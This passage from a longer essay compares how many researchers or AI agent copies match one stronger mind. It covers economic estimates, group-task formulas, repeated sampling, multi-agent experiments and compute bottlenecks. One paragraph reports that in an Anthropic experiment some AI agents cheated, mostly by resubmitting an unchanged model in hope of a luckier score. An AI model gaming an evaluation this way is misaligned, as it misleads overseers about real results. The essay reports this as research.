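Eight of the twelve weeks in the project described earlier were serial, so s is two-thirds. Two people finish the project 1.2 times as fast as one, and no number of people can finish it 1.5 times as fast. The duplication exponent λ is about 0.26 when the team grows from one person to two, but about 0.09 when it grows from one to a hundred.

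In each of these examples, λ varies with the size of the group. Duplication and coordination take up little of a pair's effort but much of a large group's. Serial steps, however, can hold back even a pair.

### The estimates behind λ

Economists who estimate λ mostly study whole industries or countries. They use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. An earlier model by Paul Romer in effect set λ at 1 and β at 0, so that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate of technology. But the number of researchers rose for decades without any such acceleration. Jones's equation allows two explanations. Ideas may have become harder to find, which β measures, or the additional researchers may have added less than the earlier ones, which λ measures.

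These explanations are very hard to tell apart because they are consistent with the same pace of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace. If λ is 1, 18 times as many researchers supply 18 times the useful effort, so progress must have become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, they supply only about 4.2 times as much (the square root of 18), so progress has become about 4.2 times harder.

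The distinction matters when comparing one system with two people, because β cancels out of that comparison and λ doesn't.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and estimate β at about 3.1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both numbers from the same data, which cover the size of the research workforce and total factor productivity from 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Both series rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

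The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82 or 0.87 depending on the method. Two standard errors either side gives a range from about −0.4 to 3, so two people might make anything from 0.8 to 8 times the progress of one. When Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the model on 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero, and concluded that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity.

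The ratio of λ to β is much easier to estimate. Assuming λ is positive, Erdil and colleagues estimate the ratio at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. Forecasters who want to know whether growth will accelerate can often work with the ratio alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does something similar, because historical data can identify λ only in combination with other quantities in the model. But the ratio doesn't determine how much more progress two people make than one. It is 0.25 when λ is 0.5 and β is 2, and also when λ is 1 and β is 4. Two people make 1.41 times one person's progress in the first case and twice one person's progress in the second.

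*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found a much lower average, about 0.2, with some evidence that publication bias had distorted it. The average was higher among studies that measured research effort by labour and lower among those that covered only rich countries.

| λ | Source of the value | Progress of two people | People needed to match one person who makes ten times the usual progress |
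|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average of published estimates | 1.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues, by assumption | 2 | 10 |
| 1.33 | Erdil and colleagues, US economy | 2.51 | 5.6 |
| 1.40 | Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over three subfields of AI | 2.64 | 5.2 |

Both ends of this table are hard to believe for two colleagues. At 0.2, a second person would add only 15% to what the first achieves alone. Values above 1 would mean that each person makes the other more productive. That certainly happens, but Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of researchers can leave out other things that help a field, such as better equipment or more computing power for experiments. If computing power grew along with the workforce, a simple estimate may be too high because it credits the researchers with progress that the computers made possible.

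Other problems push the estimates down. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, which lowers output per researcher even if nobody duplicates work. A low λ would then partly reflect differences in ability, although people usually cite it as evidence about the effect of adding people. The estimates also depend on who is counted. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where the relevant workforce could be the few people writing the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count often grows much faster, so using it makes the same progress look like a poorer return on each additional person.

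### Why more scientists may not bring more science

Yudkowsky concludes, without estimating an equation, that adding researchers yields very little extra progress. He sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance.

He considers several explanations. Problems may be getting harder at about the rate at which fields hire, although he doubts that anyone coordinates hiring well enough for the two to match. Discoveries may have to build on earlier discoveries, so once the best people are working on the most important problems, adding others does little to speed up progress. Or scientists may resist new ideas until the older generation retires, which takes as long in a large field as in a small one.

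He has also wondered why a company of ten people often seems about as innovative as one of ten thousand. He guesses that an organisation has room for only one to five people whom others allow to be important, and that everyone else senses those places are taken. He calls this the "hero theory" and concedes that the mechanism isn't very plausible. The comparison may also mislead, because few people hear about the small companies that invent nothing.

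Yudkowsky thinks the most likely causes of the poor return on additional scientists lie in how people organise science, and wouldn't necessarily affect an AI spread over more computers. People have to pass on what they know through speech and writing, and each new scientist spends many years in school learning what others already know. An AI could copy the knowledge directly. If he is right, the poor return is a bad guide to what additional copies of an AI would achieve. It would also be a bad guide to what two people can do, since a pair has no bureaucracy and both members can be important.

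### Trammell's limit on useful numbers

Even with a low λ, the growth equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines a factory where robots make robots, and the factory's owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

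Better tools could shorten this. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. Trammell calls anything of this kind "parallelization technology", meaning the means of dividing work, carrying out the parts at the same time, and putting the results back together. Another example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, either the supply of researchers or the parallelization technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer:

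effective research input = the smaller of N and P

Here N is the amount of research input available, and P is the amount that people currently know how to use at once. Suppose a laboratory's tools and methods can keep 1,000 researchers usefully busy. Growing from 500 to 1,000 researchers doubles its effective input. Growing from 1,000 to a million adds nothing until somebody finds better ways to divide the work, which is itself research that only a limited number of people can do at once.

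Trammell thinks that N has usually been the scarcer of the two, which is why economists could leave P out. AI could change that by making N grow extremely fast. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual equation still works and so do the forecasts based on it.
- If P grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology they are working on, progress still accelerates without limit, only more slowly.
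- If P grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

Two kinds of delay keep P finite in AI research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more computers can run more experiments at once but can't finish any single one sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from one another's results and combining what they find. Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate much better than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and records without years of training. This could raise P a great deal in one jump, but he argues that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might still reach the new limit.

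The factory example is a convincing argument that some limit exists, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Ten minutes is an extreme case, and a limit of a hundred million researchers would have very different consequences from a limit of a thousand. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied the question and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would separate the effect of group size from the effect of problems getting harder, which isn't possible with the historical data.

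The limit on P rarely matters in a comparison with two people, because most projects can keep two people busy. It matters more for the claim that humanity can keep up with a better mind by having many people. Once a field has more people than it can use, additional people add nothing, while a more able researcher may still help. Trammell lists growth in the intelligence of AI systems and growth in their number as separate ways for research to speed up.

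Trammell also gives a reason to prefer two people to one. Copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. A second person adds most by thinking differently from the first, and a single system has to find another way to notice its own blind spots.

### When several weaker attempts replace a stronger one

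Whether enough ordinary researchers can replace a better one depends on the task, but in the growth equation they always can. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In an additive task the contributions add up, as when people label photographs to train an AI, so two people do exactly as much as one person who works twice as fast. In a conjunctive task everyone has to succeed. If each person independently has a 90% chance of succeeding, two people both succeed only 81% of the time, so adding a person makes the group more likely to fail.

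Steiner also described tasks in which a group averages its members' judgements, such as researchers estimating how well an experiment will turn out. Averaging two independent estimates reduces the typical random error by 29%, and averaging four halves it, so it takes four people to match one whose errors are half as large. Adding people doesn't remove a bias they all share.

In a disjunctive task, one success is enough, as in breaking a code. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon published a formula for such tasks in 1955. If each person has a chance p of solving the problem, each fails with a chance of 1 − p, and all n of them fail with a chance of (1 − p)^n. In every other case somebody succeeds:

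chance that at least one of n people succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

AI developers rely on the same formula when they let a model try a problem many times.

If a worker gets each step of a project wrong 10% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the project, the chance of finishing a 20-step project is 0.9^20, or 12%. A worker who makes half as many mistakes finishes 36% of the time. If two of the weaker workers each attempt the whole project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. The chance is 32% with three workers and 40% with four, so it takes four to match the stronger worker.

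| Steps in the project | One weaker worker | Two weaker workers | One stronger worker | Weaker workers needed to match the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | 83% | 77% | 2 |
| 10 | 35% | 58% | 60% | 3 |
| 20 | 12% | 23% | 36% | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1% | 7.7% | 16 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.6% | 224 |

The stronger worker has half the error rate in every row, which is a meaningful sense of "twice as good" because an error rate has a true zero. But the pair does better on projects of up to eight steps. The stronger worker does better on longer projects, and from 25 steps onwards succeeds more than twice as often as the pair. The same advantage in ability can therefore be worth less than one extra person on a short project and more than 200 on a long one.

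The numbers for long projects depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose the two weaker workers share one project instead of attempting it separately, and one checks each step the other takes. If the checker catches half the mistakes, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the pair equals the stronger worker at any length. If the checker catches nine in ten, the rate falls to 1%, and the pair finishes a 100-step project 37% of the time, against 0.6% for the stronger worker. Two people who check each other's work can therefore achieve far more than 224 who don't. A single system can also check its own steps, but it may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it.

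The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If both workers learned the same false fact from the same textbook, they will go wrong at the same step, and the second attempt adds nothing. A similar problem arises if p is an average over problems of very different difficulty. Someone who solves 12% of the problems in a field might have a 12% chance on every problem, in which case adding similar people will help with all of them. But the 12% could also be easy problems that anyone can solve, with no chance on the rest. The formula would then predict that a second person raises the success rate to 23%, but it would stay at 12%.

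Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when breaking a code, because the message becomes readable, and usually possible with a mathematical proof. It is much harder with a proposal for a new line of research, which may take years to prove right or wrong. If the two workers on the 20-step project can't tell whose result is correct and pick one at random, they are right 12% of the time, as often as one worker alone.

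If each person's chance p of solving a problem is zero, no number of people is enough, because the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero for every n. Nobody can tell from a run of failures whether p is zero or just very small. If a hundred people have failed at a problem, a thousand might still solve it, or it might be beyond all of them.

### What groups have achieved

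In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested whether groups do better than this kind of calculation predicts. They gave students a code in which each of ten letters stood for a different digit. The students proposed sums written in letters, received the answers in letters, and tried to work out the code in as few rounds as possible. Some worked alone and others in groups of two to five. The researchers compared each group with the best of the same number of people working alone, which is a much harder standard than the average person.

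Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of individuals, so they did more than find and follow their cleverest member. They also proposed more complex sums, which gave them more information each round. Pairs did only about as well as the better of two individuals, and worse than the larger groups. Groups of four or five did not do detectably better than groups of three.

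On this task, a pair gains from having a second chance to include an able member, but apparently not from working together. Adding a third person improved performance, but adding a fourth and fifth improved it no further, which also suggests that a single λ can't describe groups of every size. The puzzles were short and had a definite answer that everyone could check, so the results are weak evidence about projects that take months, where two people can each learn something the other doesn't know.

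In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who each took part at least once over the internet. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. The players chose each move by vote, typically with about 5,000 voters. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into anything in his life.

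The result partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky notes that the team played far better than its best individual members could have. The numbers clearly helped, but thousands of people still lost to one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the match as an example of how greater ability can equal a vast increase in numbers, and argues that making AI systems smarter will often achieve far more than running twice as many of them.

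The match is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's online discussions during the game, so he knew his opponents' thinking without revealing his own. Most of the voters were also too weak to contribute to the analysis, so the team was effectively much smaller than 5,000. In Lorge and Solomon's formula a single success is enough, but this team chose moves by majority vote, so a player who found the best move still had to persuade enough ordinary players that it was the best.

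Mathematics offers a better example of how adding people can help research. In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem together in public. He proposed looking for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large grids. The only known proof relied on advanced methods from another branch of mathematics, and he wanted an elementary one. Anyone could comment, and he encouraged people to share ideas before they had fully worked them out. Over roughly five weeks, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The group published its work under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

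Unlike the chess team, participants in the Polymath project could point out mistakes within hours and could all check a proposed step, so a good idea didn't have to win a vote. But the group was unusually able. Two of its most active participants, Gowers and Terence Tao, had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The project shows that able people can achieve a great deal together very quickly, but it doesn't show that a larger number of less able people could have replaced them.

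A later Polymath project shows more clearly what a group adds. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 70 million apart, after many mathematicians had failed to establish any such limit. A Polymath group then improved his method step by step and lowered the limit to 4,680. That November James Maynard, also working alone, announced a different method that reduced the limit to 600, and Tao had independently found much the same method. The group then used the new method to lower the limit to 246.

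## A stronger AI model or more copies of a weaker one

AI allows a close approximation of a comparison that is impossible with human researchers, since no laboratory can hire a hundred identical people or the same person with twice the ability. Experimenters can run many copies of a model, give the same task to a stronger model, and compare the results on the same budget. The experiment measures how many attempts by the weaker model match one attempt by the stronger, so it doesn't need a unit of ability.

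### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to use many copies is repeated sampling, which means letting a model try the same problem many times and keeping a correct answer if one appears. Language models generate text partly at random, so two attempts usually differ. For a single problem, Lorge and Solomon's formula gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Over a set of problems, the overall success rate depends on how much the model's chances vary from one problem to the next.

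Suppose a model is given 100 problems. It has a 50% chance of solving each of the first ten, a 5% chance of solving each of the next thirty, a 0.5% chance of solving each of the thirty after that, and no chance of solving the last thirty.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved at least once, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 |
| 100 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 70 |

Each tenfold increase in the weaker model's attempts, up to a thousand, lets it solve between 16 and 29 more problems. Attempts beyond that add nothing. A stronger model that solves 23 of the problems on its first attempt does as well as the weaker model does in ten, so the weaker model is cheaper only if each of its attempts costs less than a tenth as much. If the stronger model solves 75, the weaker model can't match it with any number of attempts.

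*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found gains of this kind in practice. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. At 2024 prices, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs and cost less than one attempt by either of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

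Software comes with tests that can pick out a working fix. For problems without such tests, Brown and colleagues chose among the answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, and both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Further attempts still produced correct answers, but neither method could pick them out. Even a good checker can fail when correct answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many attempts are made.

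### Two solutions out of 68

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, gives mathematics a nearly perfect checker. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used it to test five AI models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or liked and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

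A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) settled none. Astra costs about twice as much as Sol, so the fixed budget bought about twice as much text from Sol.

Two solutions are very little evidence about a model's general ability. They are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a score of zero is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. If Astra and one other model were equally good, so that each solution was equally likely to come from either, Astra would get both a quarter of the time. The score also depends on how cost is counted. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but it didn't count because the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices. The test may also underrate every model, because a model can find a correct argument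 and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, which are more useful for comparing ability with numbers. Including these, Astra settled five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
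|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures remained unresolved after 172 attempts, between two and five on each. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much raised the total from two to five. Some of the gain may come from larger budgets per attempt rather than more attempts, since four of the successes cost more than $300.

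Astra's chance of success clearly varies a lot between problems. It succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If it had a 7% chance on every problem, it would have settled about 13 of the 61 conjectures in the same number of attempts, but it settled five. It solved two conjectures every time, three some of the time, and the rest rarely or never.

The repeats also suggest that Astra's two official solutions weren't luck. It settled problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four models had one attempt at each and failed all eight times. They are very probably weaker on those two problems, but one attempt at each is too few to show by how much. Sol's single failure on problem 74 is compatible with a 10% chance of success, a 1% chance or no chance. At 10%, Sol would need about ten attempts, or $3,000, for a solution that cost Astra $159 on average.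 At 1%, it would need about $30,000, and with no chance it would never solve the problem.

By 29 October, someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. Several problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests were therefore solvable. But developers announce their successes and not their failures, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote. Without the number of failed attempts, outsiders can't tell whether a better model or more attempts made the difference.

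### Copies that share mistakes

Additional copies help less if they tend to be wrong about the same things. Statisticians have a standard formula for this when a group averages its members' estimates. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two members' errors, n members are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to 3.6 independent estimators and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and adding more copies never raises the number above five.

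*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this loss for AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code. It fits a formula with two parameters to a small trial and estimates how many of the agents contribute independent evidence. If the formula's exponent is near zero, that number has a hard ceiling, like the limit of five above. If the exponent is greater than zero, additional agents keep adding some evidence. The paper separately measures whether agents give different answers and whether they are right and wrong on the same problems. The distinction matters because a hundred agents could all give different answers to a problem and all be wrong.

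Copies of one model sometimes solve a problem in different ways. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to problem 126 also contained three. This is encouraging for repeated sampling, but Astra could already solve these problems, so it doesn't show that the failures on the other problems were independent.

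Correlation can also decide whether to give one agent a large computing budget or many agents small ones, the choice that *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies. It assumes that an agent's edge over random guessing on a yes-or-no question grows as a power, s, of the computing it gets. Dividing a fixed budget among n agents then multiplies each agent's edge by n^(−s). If the agents vote and their errors are independent, voting strengthens a small edge by about √n, so the net effect is:

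edge of the group / edge of the single agent ≈ n^(1/2 − s)

Many small agents outperform one large agent if s is below 1/2 and do worse if it is above. With 16 agents, the group's edge is twice the single agent's when s is 0.25 and half of it when s is 0.75. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, 16 agents are equivalent to only four independent ones, so voting multiplies the edge by about 2 rather than 4. This eliminates the group's advantage when s is 0.25.

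### Teams of agents against single agents

Agents that exchange results often duplicate each other's work, although in principle they could divide it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared their notes and attempts while working on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Two of them built the same feature at the same time, noticed, and recorded the overlap. One then posted a note claiming the next piece of work, but the other built it too. Within 13 minutes they had written two features twice, and neither second version improved the best score. Agents could learn from the shared notes what others had finished, but not reliably what others were about to try.

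Dividing the work explicitly seems to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents with shared results and specialised roles produced kernels that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those from agents that only shared results. These ranges imply that in at least one case, agents that only shared results did worse than independent agents.

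*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic) ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The group improved faster and ended with a better result when each copy started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the copies soon converged on a few ideas. A later Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no benefit from giving five agents different directions written by people. The later experiment used a newer model and different problems, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how much variety helps.

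Teams of agents mostly show modest gains over a single agent. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole software projects, and working in parallel raised the final score slightly. Some of the difference came from how the code was organised. On one task the single agent put nearly everything in one file, and the team did clearly better at equal cost. Where the single agent divided its code into modules, the gap was small or reversed. A team can therefore do better because it has to organise its work, which a single agent could also do, rather than because it has more agents.

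*Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of five kinds of team and single-agent set-ups in 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computing power. The gain from coordination shrank as the single agent got stronger. If this holds generally, improving a model reduces the value of putting it in a team. But a strong agent may already have been close to the top score, leaving a team little to add. The result would then not show how much teams help with problems too hard for any single agent.

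### How progress grows with the number of agents

Trammell proposed giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The closest studies each lack part of that experiment.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, fits a formula that predicts a score out of 100 from the number of agents, N, and the time they have, T:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = a × log(cT + 1) × log(bN + 1)

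The researchers fitted the constants a, b and c to the data. The score rises slowly as agents are added. For example, if b is 1 and one agent scores 50, three agents would score 67, 15 would score 80 and 255 would score 89. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, and they required the score to approach 100 as the number of agents grows. So even a good fit can't show that enough agents would solve every problem, because they built that assumption into the formula.

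Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a larger range of team sizes. *Avalon-M1* reports that Anthropic ran teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, and that scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew. This is close to Trammell's design, but the figures are the company's own, and a task score isn't the same as research progress.

Two papers tested versions of the problem that Trammell suggested, training a small language model more efficiently, and got different results. In *AutoScientists* (2026), each experiment was a five-minute training run on one chip. The agents formed three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training). They found seven improvements of different kinds, and the paper attributes their advantage over a single agent to exploring several directions at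 once. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did no better than one on this kind of task. They did help on the three other tasks, raising the best score on one by 21%, but progress there soon slowed, and the second half of the budget added only 1.2%. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent such plateaus. Making them periodically discard their working history and start afresh worked better, which suggests that part of the limit came from agents getting stuck in their earlier ideas rather than from their number.

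Adding agents can make research much faster when each one has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a physical robot, tested its own idea and copied successful methods from the others. Groups with more agent–robot pairs found a reliable way to do the task much faster. This is evidence that experiments can run in parallel, but the larger groups also had more robots, so the study doesn't compare ways to spend a fixed budget.

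The largest group worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Avalon-M1* reports that the group behind OpenAI's claimed solution contained about ten thousand agents at once. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems, and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show whether ten thousand agents were necessary or whether the quality of the model mattered more.

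### Comparisons with human researchers

Anthropic has published several comparisons between its models and people, all using its own figures. In one, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

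Speed-ups multiply, so dividing 52 by 4 does not show that the model is worth 13 people. Two successive fourfold improvements make the code 16 times as fast. If a person could keep improving the code at the same rate, reaching a 52-fold speed-up would take about 2.9 times as long as reaching a fourfold one, or roughly 11 to 23 hours. But the later improvements are probably much harder to find, and many people might never reach 52, however long they worked. Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute figure, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was.

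Anthropic also tested how well models judge what to do next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

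Wen and colleagues compared their nine AI agents with two of the human authors. They scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. The two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The agents were free to invent new methods and had far more working hours than two people could have worked in that time, so the result reflects their numbers and different assignment as well as their ability. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model with Anthropic's own training system, it brought no significant improvement.

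The later experiment, by Chen and colleagues, used a larger human sample. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of bad behaviour such as deception or flattery. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

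The people never saw how their ideas scored and had no chance to revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people also submitted only 30 ideas, or about four for each problem, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. Scores were noisy, so taking the highest of that many favours the agents even if their typical idea is no better. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from the reported results. Although the experiment is much weaker evidence that one agent has better ideas than one person, it is still good evidence that agents with a measurable goal can search many more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour for the model against $150 for a researcher.

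Research without a score to improve gave a very different result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

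The agents did all of the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. (The weaknesses of current models aren't confined to open-ended work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.)

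Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the failures suggest that running more copies would have helped little. Repeated sampling needs a way to pick out the good paper, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft it saw. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. The agents also stopped with most of their model budgets unspent. One had used just over a third and the other about 40%, and both had rated their own final papers below the standard for acceptance.

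## What holds back even a better researcher

More money would probably not have saved those two rejected papers, but even a researcher with better judgement can run short of computers and time. Testing an idea for improving an AI model usually requires training one, which occupies chips that colleagues also want.

If each round of a project takes a week of thinking and a week of waiting for an experiment, someone who thinks twice as fast finishes a round in a week and a half instead of two weeks, and so makes 1.33 times as much progress. Someone who thinks infinitely fast still waits a week in every round, and so makes only twice as much progress. Two ordinary people who split the thinking perfectly do no better than the one who thinks twice as fast. But someone who learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many rounds, and so makes twice as much progress without thinking any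 faster.

Real projects are less rigid, because a researcher can plan the next experiment while one is running, try an idea on a small model first, or think harder about which experiments to skip. With a fixed number of computers, how much a better researcher gains depends on how far thinking can replace experiments in these ways.

Research also depends on data and luck. In a scenario called AI 2027, AI research eventually becomes 1,000 times as productive. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* objects that this could happen only if inefficient computing and the difficulty of implementing ideas were all that slowed research down. In practice, researchers also explore data, build up intuitions and start big training runs on a hunch. In one project, a small set of synthetic data for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which the post calls a lucky find.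 Faster coding wouldn't obviously lead to more such finds, although running more experiments would create more chances for them.

### A formula for thinking and computing

Economists often describe how workers and machines combine with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought applies it to AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*:

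Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight on computing. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. (It has nothing to do with the correlation ρ in the formula for copies that share mistakes.) Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead:

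σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The scarcer input limits output if σ is below 1, but if σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The project that alternates weeks of thinking and waiting fits the formula with equal weights and a σ of 0.5.

Davidson's main example uses equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. Let K, L and Y all equal 1 for a laboratory with one ordinary researcher. If the labour doubles and the computers stay the same, progress rises about 1.4 times:

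Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−0.2)]^(−5) ≈ 1.40

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so even unlimited labour can't raise progress more than 32 times:

Y = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Progress approaches this ceiling slowly. It doubles with about 4.5 times the labour, rises sixfold with 100 times the labour, and rises 24-fold with a million times the labour.

| ρ | σ | Progress with twice the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
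|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 4 |
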